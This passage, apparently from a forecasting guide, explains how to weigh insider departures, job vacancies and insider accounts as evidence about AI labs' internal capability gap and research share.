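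An insider who gives up a job can be more convincing than one who is quoted anonymously. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and several others with senior safety or ethics roles had left the company by August 2026. Their departures would be strong evidence if they had said they were leaving because of what they had seen in unreleased models. Without stated reasons, the departures are weak evidence, because senior staff at AI companies have plenty of other opportunities.

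Later confirmation matters most in judging an insider's claim, but each part of the claim has to be confirmed separately. Kaplan's chart showed that Anthropic had a better model, but it didn't show whether staff were right about the model's dangers. Forecasters can record what each reporter's sources said and when, then score those statements for accuracy as facts emerge.

### Hiring and insiders on the four tests

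Hiring is very indirect evidence of the research share and has almost no bearing on the capability gap. Vacancies are timely, because careers pages change daily and an advertisement can appear months before a project starts. All the big labs advertise jobs, but their listings don't cover work done by contractors or a parent company. In March, for example, xAI had 27 openings for people to produce or label training data, work that other labs mostly outsource. Labs have little reason to fake a vacancy, though they can leave old ones up or word them vaguely. Vacancies can help a forecaster spot new projects, but they don't justify changing an estimate of the research share.

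Insiders who have used both the internal and the public models can be very direct sources on the capability gap. Their accounts can also be the earliest evidence, since an employee can describe a model months before its system card appears. They seldom say anything precise about the research share, which most engineers probably don't know. Coverage is also poor. Most of the recent accounts come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so silence from Google DeepMind's staff is little evidence that its gap is small.

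The main weakness of insider accounts is distortion. Anonymous sources can exaggerate without consequences, and named executives can mislead with statements that are technically true. Many independent sources who agree on a checkable detail might justify adding a month or two to an estimate of how far a lab's internal models are ahead of its public ones. A single anonymous account shouldn't change the estimate by more than a week or so, and an untraceable rumour shouldn't change it at all.
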